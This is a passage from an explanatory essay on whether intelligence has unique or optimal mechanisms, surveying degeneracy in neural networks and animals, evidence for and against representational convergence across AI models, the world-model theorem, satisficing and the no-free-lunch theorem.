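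The missing measurements will be harder to get in mammals. Researchers can take as long as they need to scan a dead brain, so the main obstacles are cost and data. Reconstruction cost roughly $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At the lower price, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, and its neurons are larger and harder to trace. Researchers have to record activity in a living animal, however, and the largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and are too slow to catch individual pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. They describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

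They also say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or the copy might also need neuropeptides, hormones and the glial cells that surround neurons. So there is no agreed list of what a part-level plan of a brain would have to describe. The worm is the obvious animal to test this on, because researchers can add one kind of detail at a time to a model of it and see whether the model behaves more like the real worm.

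Even a successful copy of a human brain would record what evolution and a lifetime of learning had already produced. It might still help designers write their own plan. They could stop the copy, delete a group of neurons, restart it from the same state and compare the results, which nobody can do with a living brain.

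## Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

Dehghani says that more than one mechanism can produce intelligence. Biologists use the word *degeneracy* when structurally different mechanisms perform the same function. Redundancy means having spare copies of the same mechanism. A house with two identical gas boilers has redundancy, but a gas cut disables both. If a wood stove replaces one of the boilers, the house has degeneracy instead, and the stove still works when the gas stops.

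Philosophers have a related idea, *multiple realizability*, that one kind of mental state, such as pain, could occur in things made of very different materials. An octopus and a human might both feel pain, although their nervous systems have little in common. Multiple realizability is a claim about what mental states are, while degeneracy is about how something gets done. A chess program that runs on two makes of chip is multiply realized, but it isn't an example of degeneracy because it chooses its moves by the same method on both.

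### Forty-eight settings of one mechanism

Two networks can have different weights and still work in exactly the same way. Take a layer of three units that each apply tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*, adds a bias *b* and applies tanh. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight *v* and adds up the three:

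output = *v*₁ tanh(*w*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *v*₂ tanh(*w*₂*x* + *b*₂) + *v*₃ tanh(*w*₃*x* + *b*₃)

The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so you can arrange the three units in 3! = 6 ways. Because tanh(−2) = −tanh(2), reversing the signs of a unit's *w* and *b* reverses the sign of its result, and reversing *v* as well restores the unit's original contribution to the sum. You can do this or not for each unit, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. If no two units are alike and none is idle, 6 × 8 = 48 settings of the weights give the same output for every input, by the same steps under different labels. With 64 units there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ such settings.

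The two egg counters from the first section differed no more than this. One ended up with the weights 2.71 and 2.21, and the other with the same weights in the opposite order, but both multiply the number of boxes by six in two steps.

So researchers can't establish degeneracy just by finding that two networks have different weights. One test is to remove the same part from both and see what breaks. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, did this with recurrent networks, in which the neurons' activity at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. Two 72-neuron networks had learned to store a sequence and replay it perfectly. In one, deleting a certain block of interactions left the replay perfect, while deleting another cut its accuracy to about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither deletion harmed the other network's replay, because those interactions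 were already almost absent.

A part that does nothing on one task may be needed for another. The kind of block that the first network could do without was essential in networks that Dräger trained to generate waves. The networks are few and small, but they show that "the same behaviour" always means the same behaviour on some range of inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It is simple enough that researchers can train a small network to do it and then work out in detail how the network does it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) describes two methods that networks use. Both begin by placing each number at a point on a circle.

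A network that uses the *clock* method adds the two angles. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees clockwise from the top and five o'clock is 150, so the total is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, or two o'clock. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, so it finds the new angle by multiplying coordinates, following the formula cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

A network that uses the *pizza* method averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, where the toppings would be. For nine and five, it points towards seven o'clock. The network then doubles that angle, which gives 14 hours, or two o'clock again. This method needs absolute values, which a layer of ordinary artificial neurons can easily compute, but it doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

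Both methods give correct answers, but they score the possible answers differently. If *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, *c* is a possible answer and *k* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the formulas in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) amount to:

clock score = cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Three and nine are opposite each other on the dial, so their average is the centre, which has no direction, and the factor is zero. Networks use several circles with different spacings, so two numbers that cancel out on one circle may not do so on the others.

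It is debatable how different these methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one.

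Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Finding the sums for which a network's confidence is lowest requires the more detailed account, since only the pizza network's scores drop when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

### Crabs, lobsters and rats

In crabs and lobsters, a small circuit of neurons works the stomach muscles by firing in a steady three-part rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synapse strengths. Roughly 450,000 of them, only about 2%, produced a rhythm like that of real animals. Within that group, a given synapse could be weak in one circuit and strong in another.

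A simulation like this can show which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, looked for degeneracy in living rats. They trained many rats on a task in which the context determines which evidence the animal should add up and which it should ignore. Under assumptions supported by data from rats and monkeys, they first showed mathematically that any network that does this must use some combination of three mechanisms. Roughly, the context can change how strongly the evidence enters the decision circuit directly, how strongly it enters indirectly, or how the circuit processes it once inside.

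The rats all performed well but differed substantially in how they did it. The theory also predicted that a rat's mixture of solutions would show up in particular details of its behaviour as well as in its neurons, and the data supported this. So the rats behaved the same only on a coarse measure, how often they were right.

### Hundreds of networks on one task

Researchers can repeat this kind of study with as many artificial networks as they like. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with 10,000 networks of two neurons and four weights. Each network was trained to get from a fixed starting state to a target state in ten units of time. Some networks settled near the target and stayed there, others kept circling past it, and others passed through it before their activity faded. The training objective measured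 only the state at the tenth unit, so it did not distinguish between these behaviours.

They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 neurons each, to reproduce a time interval. Each network received two pulses and then had to wait the same length of time before producing its own. During training, the interval was always between 20 and 50 steps. One network solved this by starting a countdown from 50 at the first pulse and setting it back to an earlier point at the second. When the interval was longer than any in training, the countdown ran out and the network responded before the second pulse. Another network kept the two waits separate and began to oscillate on long intervals. The 400 networks fell into a handful of types, four of which were common.

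Earlier work on thousands of networks found much more agreement. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tasks and to their own use of inputs outside the training range.

Networks trained on the same task can also be alike in some ways and different in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds to switch between four rhythms. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons. The way the other three rhythms shared neurons varied from run to run, as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms.

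Researchers have some idea of what increases or reduces this variation. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights less alike. Larger networks, and penalties that favour simple wiring, reduced the differences in activity, weights and behaviour outside the training range. If the first result carries over to general intelligence, a much harder task, its solutions may vary less in their activity than those of a toy task, though this is a large extrapolation from four small tasks.

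Changing the seed may also reveal only a small fraction of the possible solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on a task much like the rats', with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 found the same solution, in which the network's state moves along a line of resting points and its position on the line records the running total. This result does not show that the task has only one solution.

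To look for other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan trained a new network with a penalty for resembling an old one. The penalty was high when a weighted sum of the new network's activity could predict the old network's activity. If they had penalised prediction in the other direction, the new network could have kept the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. The new network solved the task by oscillating, and the shape of the oscillation showed which context it was in. They report that such forced alternatives sometimes do better than the usual solution under difficult conditions or outside the training range. They also note that when Pagan and colleagues trained artificial networks on the rats' task, the networks' solutions fell in only one corner of the range that fits the neural data.

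So ordinary training favours some of the available solutions, and other pressures would favour different ones. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, worked this out for a very simple task, in which a network receives a number and must give it back after a delay. If the aim is to keep the weights small, the best solution is to hold the number in one steady pattern of activity. If the aim is to keep the activity low, it is better to pass the number down a long chain of patterns, faintly at first, and amplify it just before it is needed. The chain needs large weights and is very sensitive to noise. In a model of a brain area that prepares movements, the solutions that best resembled recordings from animals combined resistance to noise with moderately low activity.

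### Two networks that draw one skull

In all these cases researchers had to infer the mechanism from indirect signs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where researchers could look at the mechanism directly. It uses networks from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from its own small network, which took the coordinates of a point and returned a colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the program made altered copies of those pictures' networks for the next round. Nobody set a target, but over many rounds visitors arrived at recognisable images, including a skull.

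Kumar and colleagues took the architecture of the skull network, converted it to a form that gradient descent could train, and gave it new random weights. They then trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every point in the skull picture. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

The input is a position in the picture, so each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull don't match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this patchwork a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing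 the left and right sides, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*.

They also varied single weights gradually and watched how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained skull, changing a weight smears the image and breaks its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the Picbreeder apple swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

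Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network is just as orderly, with its order spread across combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Redrawing the activity along its main directions of variation made it only slightly tidier. When they changed weights in random combinations, again only the Picbreeder network gave sensible variations. Training with a more standard type of neuron left the patchwork in place.

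The finding is striking, but it covers only three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues judged largely by eye which variations were meaningful. The breeders were human, and humans like symmetry and faces, so it isn't surprising that their networks vary in ways that humans find meaningful. The two networks also had very different histories, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary method, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced more bloated networks than the human breeders had. That suggests the fixed target is a more likely cause than gradient descent, though they say the causes aren't fully understood.

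It is also unclear how far the finding extends to large models. Kumar and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for the two cases. GPT-4 gets both right. They concede that it may have unified its arithmetic, or may only have seen enough examples to cover both cases. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that such patchworks are a real possibility but agrees with other philosophers that some networks discover simple structures that apply across their whole domain.

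### What the patchwork costs

How a network draws the skull matters because networks that draw the same picture can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull paper, show this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They taught each network to open the skull's mouth and close it again, 30 times over, using only the pixels in one part of the picture. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact. The trained network gradually ruined it, even with the best training settings the researchers could find for it.

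The absolute value function, |*x*|, shows why in a simpler case. Its graph is a V, and a person can build a network for it by hand from two neurons, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). If one later weight controls the slope of both sides, training on positive numbers alone can flatten the whole V. A network that has learned the two sides separately will flatten the positive side, but the negative side may change in any way. In the experiments, the hand-built networks forgot much less than the trained ones, as long as the slope changed in small steps.

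The Picbreeder network's advantage depends on which change it has to learn next. When Lehman and Stanley painted an X on one side of the skull, which broke its symmetry, all the networks forgot badly. Most of their tests also favoured the Picbreeder network, because they used changes it could already make by altering one weight. To try to address this, they had an image-editing program invent new targets, such as a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, although not every invented target worked equally well.

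Gradient descent may not have to produce patchworks either. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, again including Lehman and Stanley, added a second network trained to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026). A butterfly network trained this way had a visibly more regular internal structure. On modular division, the method cut the number of training steps the main network needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12 in the median case, not counting the work of training the second network. If the method works on larger models, developers could influence which kind of solution they get without designing it.

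### When non-uniqueness matters to a designer

Relabelling a network's weights never matters, because the network still does the same thing on every input. Different mechanisms that agree on every input, like the two skulls, matter only to someone who wants to change the network later. A designer has a more serious problem when solutions pass the same tests but behave differently in other situations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar point about internal representations, which can be equivalent on all the observed data and still differ once someone intervenes.

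This happens in language models too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and nobody could have picked the best copy from the ordinary test scores.

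The seed doesn't always make that much difference. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared 50 complete training runs of language models with up to 410 million weights, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs mostly developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. But these models are tiny by current standards, and models that develop similarly on the measures the researchers chose could still disagree in the way the swapped sentences exposed.

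A designer can respond by testing more widely, adding requirements that exclude some of the solutions, or examining the network's internal activity. Turner and colleagues used a network's activity on ordinary trials to partly predict which type it belonged to, and so how it would behave outside its training range.

An engineer who designs a mechanism and understands it, as bridge engineers do, knows which of the possible solutions she has chosen. Developers who train a network specify the tests and get whichever passing solution the training run happens to reach. Having more than one possible solution is therefore more of a problem for the developers than for the engineer.

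## How far separately made systems converge

If nearly all good solutions were alike, developers would have less reason to care which one they get. Some researchers think neural networks do become more alike as they improve. If they are right, Dehghani's claim that intelligence has no unique solution is weaker than the toy networks suggest, and designers might hope to identify the common solution and build it directly.

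*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this idea. A network's *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The paper proposes that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world behind the data, even if one network has seen only pictures and the other has read only text. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real objects.

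### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which inputs lie close together in each one. Comparing two representations number by number wouldn't be useful, because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. For each input, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and took the fraction that appeared on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions, so it runs from 0 to 1.

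Suppose a vision model receives five photographs, a language model receives their captions, and *k* = 2. For simplicity, let each representation be a single number. The vision model places the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the cart at 7 and the lorry at 8. The language model places the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the lorry at 5, the cart at 7 and the horse at 8, close to the cart, perhaps because people often mention horses and carts together.

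| Input | Nearest two in the vision model | Nearest two in the language model | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, lorry | 1/2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, lorry | 1/2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | cart, lorry | 0 |
| Cart | lorry, horse | horse, lorry | 1 |
| Lorry | cart, horse | cart, horse | 1 |

The fractions add up to 3, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The score expected by chance is already 0.5, because each input has only four possible neighbours and two lists drawn at random would share half their entries on average. For *n* inputs, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1).

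Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

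### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations that worked for the earlier ones. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further. The first cause fits the previous section's finding that harder tasks made small networks' activity more alike.

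They also give a mathematical argument for a common kind of training, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under certain conditions, the best such network has

similarity of *a* and *b* = log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ] + constant.

The ratio in the brackets measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If sheep and grass each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, chance would give 0.01%, so the ratio is 50. If every event in the world had exactly one photograph and one caption, the ratio would be the same whether you counted photographs or captions, so the two networks would end up with the same similarities.

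Colours provide some support. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement as in language models and in human perception. But most of the world doesn't meet the condition. A caption rarely describes every detail of a photograph, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from one of the paper's reviewers.

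Separately trained networks are also not fully independent of one another. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) add in *Back into Plato's Cave* that we would expect some broad agreement anyway because the networks' internet data overlaps.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A horse in poor light can cause the same internal activity as a dog, so a correlation between that activity and dogs doesn't settle what the activity represents. Two models could agree perfectly and the question would remain open. They conclude that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The weaker claim might be enough for a designer, who could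 copy a useful structure without knowing whether it mirrors reality.

### Which agreement survives correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons large networks can look alike by accident. First, some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among inputs. Their scores rise when representations have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even if the representations are random. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

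To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures. They repeated the search for the best pair of layers on many shuffled sets and found a threshold that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. If shuffled captions give a threshold of 0.2, an observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.

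They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. (Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.)

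But unlike CKA, neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers all the inputs but still ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that both models share. Across the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with model size and ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did (a rank correlation of 0.968), so the agreement isn't confined to small neighbourhoods.

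You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the rescaled distances and a smaller *τ* makes the test stricter. In the example with five inputs, the cart and the lorry are neighbours in both models, but they are 1 apart in one and 2 apart in the other. Their link would get a weight of 0.5 at *τ* = 1 and about 0.001 at *τ* = 0.1. For the real models, neighbour overlap kept 86% of its value at *τ* = 1, 39% at *τ* = 0.1 and 6% at *τ* = 0.01. Scores are bound to fall as the test gets stricter, so these percentages alone prove little. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models over smaller ones also faded.

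Koepke and colleagues make a more damaging criticism, which applies to all of these results because they use the same 1,024 pictures. In such a small collection, some of an input's ten nearest neighbours are only loosely related to it, so two models may agree on a neighbour because nothing better is available. When Koepke and colleagues searched a collection of 15 million pictures instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall isn't just a product of the measure.

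With more pictures available, a vision model might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches it with captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, overlap stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation for the differences. In a comparison of 55 language models, the tendency for more capable models to overlap more did not continue among recent ones when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly held on tests closer to predicting text.

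### Predicting what happens next

The models discussed so far encode single pictures or pieces of text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, looked for convergence in *world models*, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts. They took four types of vision network (DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet) and kept their weights fixed. They then trained a six-layer network on top of each to predict the next encoded frame from earlier frames and actions. They repeated this in five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope.

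The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE generally became more similar to a reference predictor built on DINOv2 during training, as measured by neighbour overlap, though not steadily. The predictor built on ResNet did not become more similar, even though it reached the goal in the maze in 76% of trials, about as often as three of the four DINOv2 versions (72 to 74%). ResNet is an older type of network that filters small patches of an image, while the others are transformers, which relate all the patches to each other.

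Li and colleagues also tested whether the predictors' parts were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to translate between them. In the maze, DINOv2 layers followed by SigLIP layers succeeded in 90% of trials, and the worst combination succeeded in 72%. In a harder task with a wall, success rates ranged from 64% for SigLIP followed by DINOv2 to 0% for MAE followed by SigLIP. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to MAE, which was a weaker planner there. But the intact MAE model succeeded in more than half of its trials, so weak planning doesn't obviously explain the 0% result.

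### Brains as a comparison

Language models can be compared with human brains, which were not trained on the internet. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. In most of these studies, researchers gave a model the same material that people read or heard in a scanner. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the scans from the model's activity, and scored the match by the correlation between predicted and real scans.

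Larger models generally predicted brain activity better. In one study, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and in another, training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average. However, larger models tend to have longer representations, which give the formula more numbers to work with, much as they inflate CKA. When one group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies broadly support the Platonic hypothesis, but their review is qualitative and doesn't combine the results into an overall effect size. A good linear prediction is also weak evidence that a brain and a model work alike, because the formula can use whichever parts of the model's activity help the prediction.

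Birds and mammals are a better test of whether separate histories lead to similar circuits. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and members of both groups can solve difficult problems. Mammals do much of their processing of sight and sound in the neocortex, a layered sheet of neurons. Birds do comparable work in clusters of neurons without that layering, but the signals pass through a similar series of stages.

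*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Neurons with equivalent positions in the circuit formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain, and their patterns of gene activity diverged early. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved their similar circuits separately. The independence is only partial, because both groups also inherited much from their common ancestor. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that many of the excitatory types had diverged.

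### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, one kind of convergence is unavoidable. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can extract an accurate world model from its choices.

The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. It also assumes that these probabilities don't change over time and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals with several steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For every goal up to some number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

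The proof infers the environment from how an agent pursues carefully chosen goals, without looking inside the agent. Suppose you want to know how often a stiff lever works. You give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Pressing a red button commits it to having the lever work at most *k* times in 100 pulls, and pressing a blue button commits it to more than *k*. If the lever works 70% of the time, a perfect agent presses blue for every *k* up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, so you can read off a probability of about 0.7. An agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate must still switch somewhere between 68 and 72. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model, and goals with more pulls give better estimates.

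The guarantee doesn't hold for agents that handle only goals one step away, because their choices don't reveal enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and proves that mastering a narrower set of goals is enough for the guarantee to hold.

A precursor of this theorem is the good-regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They considered devices that keep a system's outcomes as predictable as possible, and showed that the simplest of the best ones always responds the same way to the same state. They called this correspondence a model. In that minimal sense, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 18 degrees contains a model of the room. The newer theorem yields a much richer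 model, a set of probabilities that anyone could use to simulate the environment.

The newer theorem still places almost no constraint on the agent's internal structure. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so two agents that always choose alike yield the same world model, even if they are built differently. One might store the model in a single component, while the other spreads it across its weights like the patchwork in the trained skull network. The more finely the goals distinguish between states, the more detailed the model has to be. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The theorem's performance condition is also demanding, since no person comes close to the best possible result on every long goal.

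### Designing from what systems share

Convergence and degeneracy are compatible because solutions can agree at one level of description and differ at another. The clock and pizza networks give the same answers by different methods. Birds and mammals pass signals through similar stages using neurons with different origins. Two vision models can place mostly the same images closest to a given photograph and have no weights in common. It is safe to say that the parts of a solution are not unique, but much less safe to say so of its function or the relations between its representations.

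A designer who knew those relations would have more than a behavioural specification but less than a part-level plan. She would know which inputs the system should represent as similar, but many different sets of weights would produce those similarities. She would also usually have to measure the relations in networks that somebody had already trained, which makes them more like a description of an existing system than a plan for building a new one.

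The formula for similarities is a partial exception, because it lets a designer work out part of the design in advance, calculating the arrangement of colours from counts without first training a network. But the counts have to come from data, and the result covers only how a system encodes colours, not how it should reason about them or act on them.

The world-model theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent must have accurate information about how its surroundings behave, but it doesn't supply that information. People can write the world model for a board game by hand, because it consists of the game's rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for a kitchen, let alone for everything a general intelligence might encounter.

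Interchangeable parts would be the most useful form of convergence for engineers, who often build with components whose internals they didn't design. If separately trained networks reliably developed components that fitted together, people could plan a system at the level of those components and leave the weights to training. The joined predictors are an early test of this. In the wall task, their success rate was 50% with SigLIP before MAE and zero in the reverse order.

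## What it means to call intelligence non-optimal

Dehghani says that the mechanisms behind intelligence are non-unique and non-optimal. "Optimal" means little until someone specifies the goal, the problems, and the time available. In chess, the best move against a perfect opponent may be a quiet one that holds a draw, while a risky trap wins more often against a beginner. A player who wants to teach the beginner may prefer a third move. With ten seconds left on the clock, a player does better to make a decent move than to run out of time looking for the best one.

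A claim about optimality needs a measure, a set of problems, and limits on time, memory and energy. Dehghani gives none of these. He writes that trial and error seems to be "the optimal path" to a solution that may not itself be optimal. That makes sense only if he counts the resources used in searching when he judges the path but not the solution.

### Satisficing and tinkering

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people rarely look for the best option. Instead, they set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called *satisficing*. He and James March compared this to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with rather than the sharpest one.

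The difference in effort can be enormous. Suppose any needle in the sharpest 1% will sew. If you draw needles at random, you have a 99% chance of finding a good one within 459 draws, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. That holds however large the haystack is, whereas to be sure of having the sharpest needle you must check them all. (If only one needle in a trillion will sew, satisficing is slow too.)

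Evolution also produces traits that work without being optimal, but for a different reason. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), which Dehghani cites, the biologist François Jacob contrasted the engineer, who works from a plan with materials chosen for the job, with the tinkerer, who uses whatever is available. His example was the lung, which began as part of the gullet in fish that swallowed air. An animal only has to compete with its living rivals, so natural selection can leave flaws in place for a very long time. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye has no blind spot because its fibres run behind these cells.

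Jacob's argument is a good reason to expect evolved brains to be non-optimal. But it depends on how evolution works, not on what intelligence requires. An engineer designing an eye, for example, could put the wiring at the back.

### No free lunch on three points

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out a best method for any learner, evolved or designed. David Wolpert proved one for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. According to the theorem for learning, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible problems, with equal weight on each.

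Three points are enough to check it. Each point has a hidden answer, yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the answers at the first two points and guesses the third. The copier guesses no if both answers were no, and yes otherwise. The contrarian always guesses the opposite.

| First | Second | Third | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
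| yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| yes | no | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| yes | no | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | yes | yes | yes (right) | no (wrong) |
| no | yes | no | yes (wrong) | no (right) |
| no | no | yes | no (wrong) | yes (right) |
| no | no | no | no (right) | yes (wrong) |

Both are right four times out of eight. No rule can do better, because whatever the first two answers are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give different answers for the third point.

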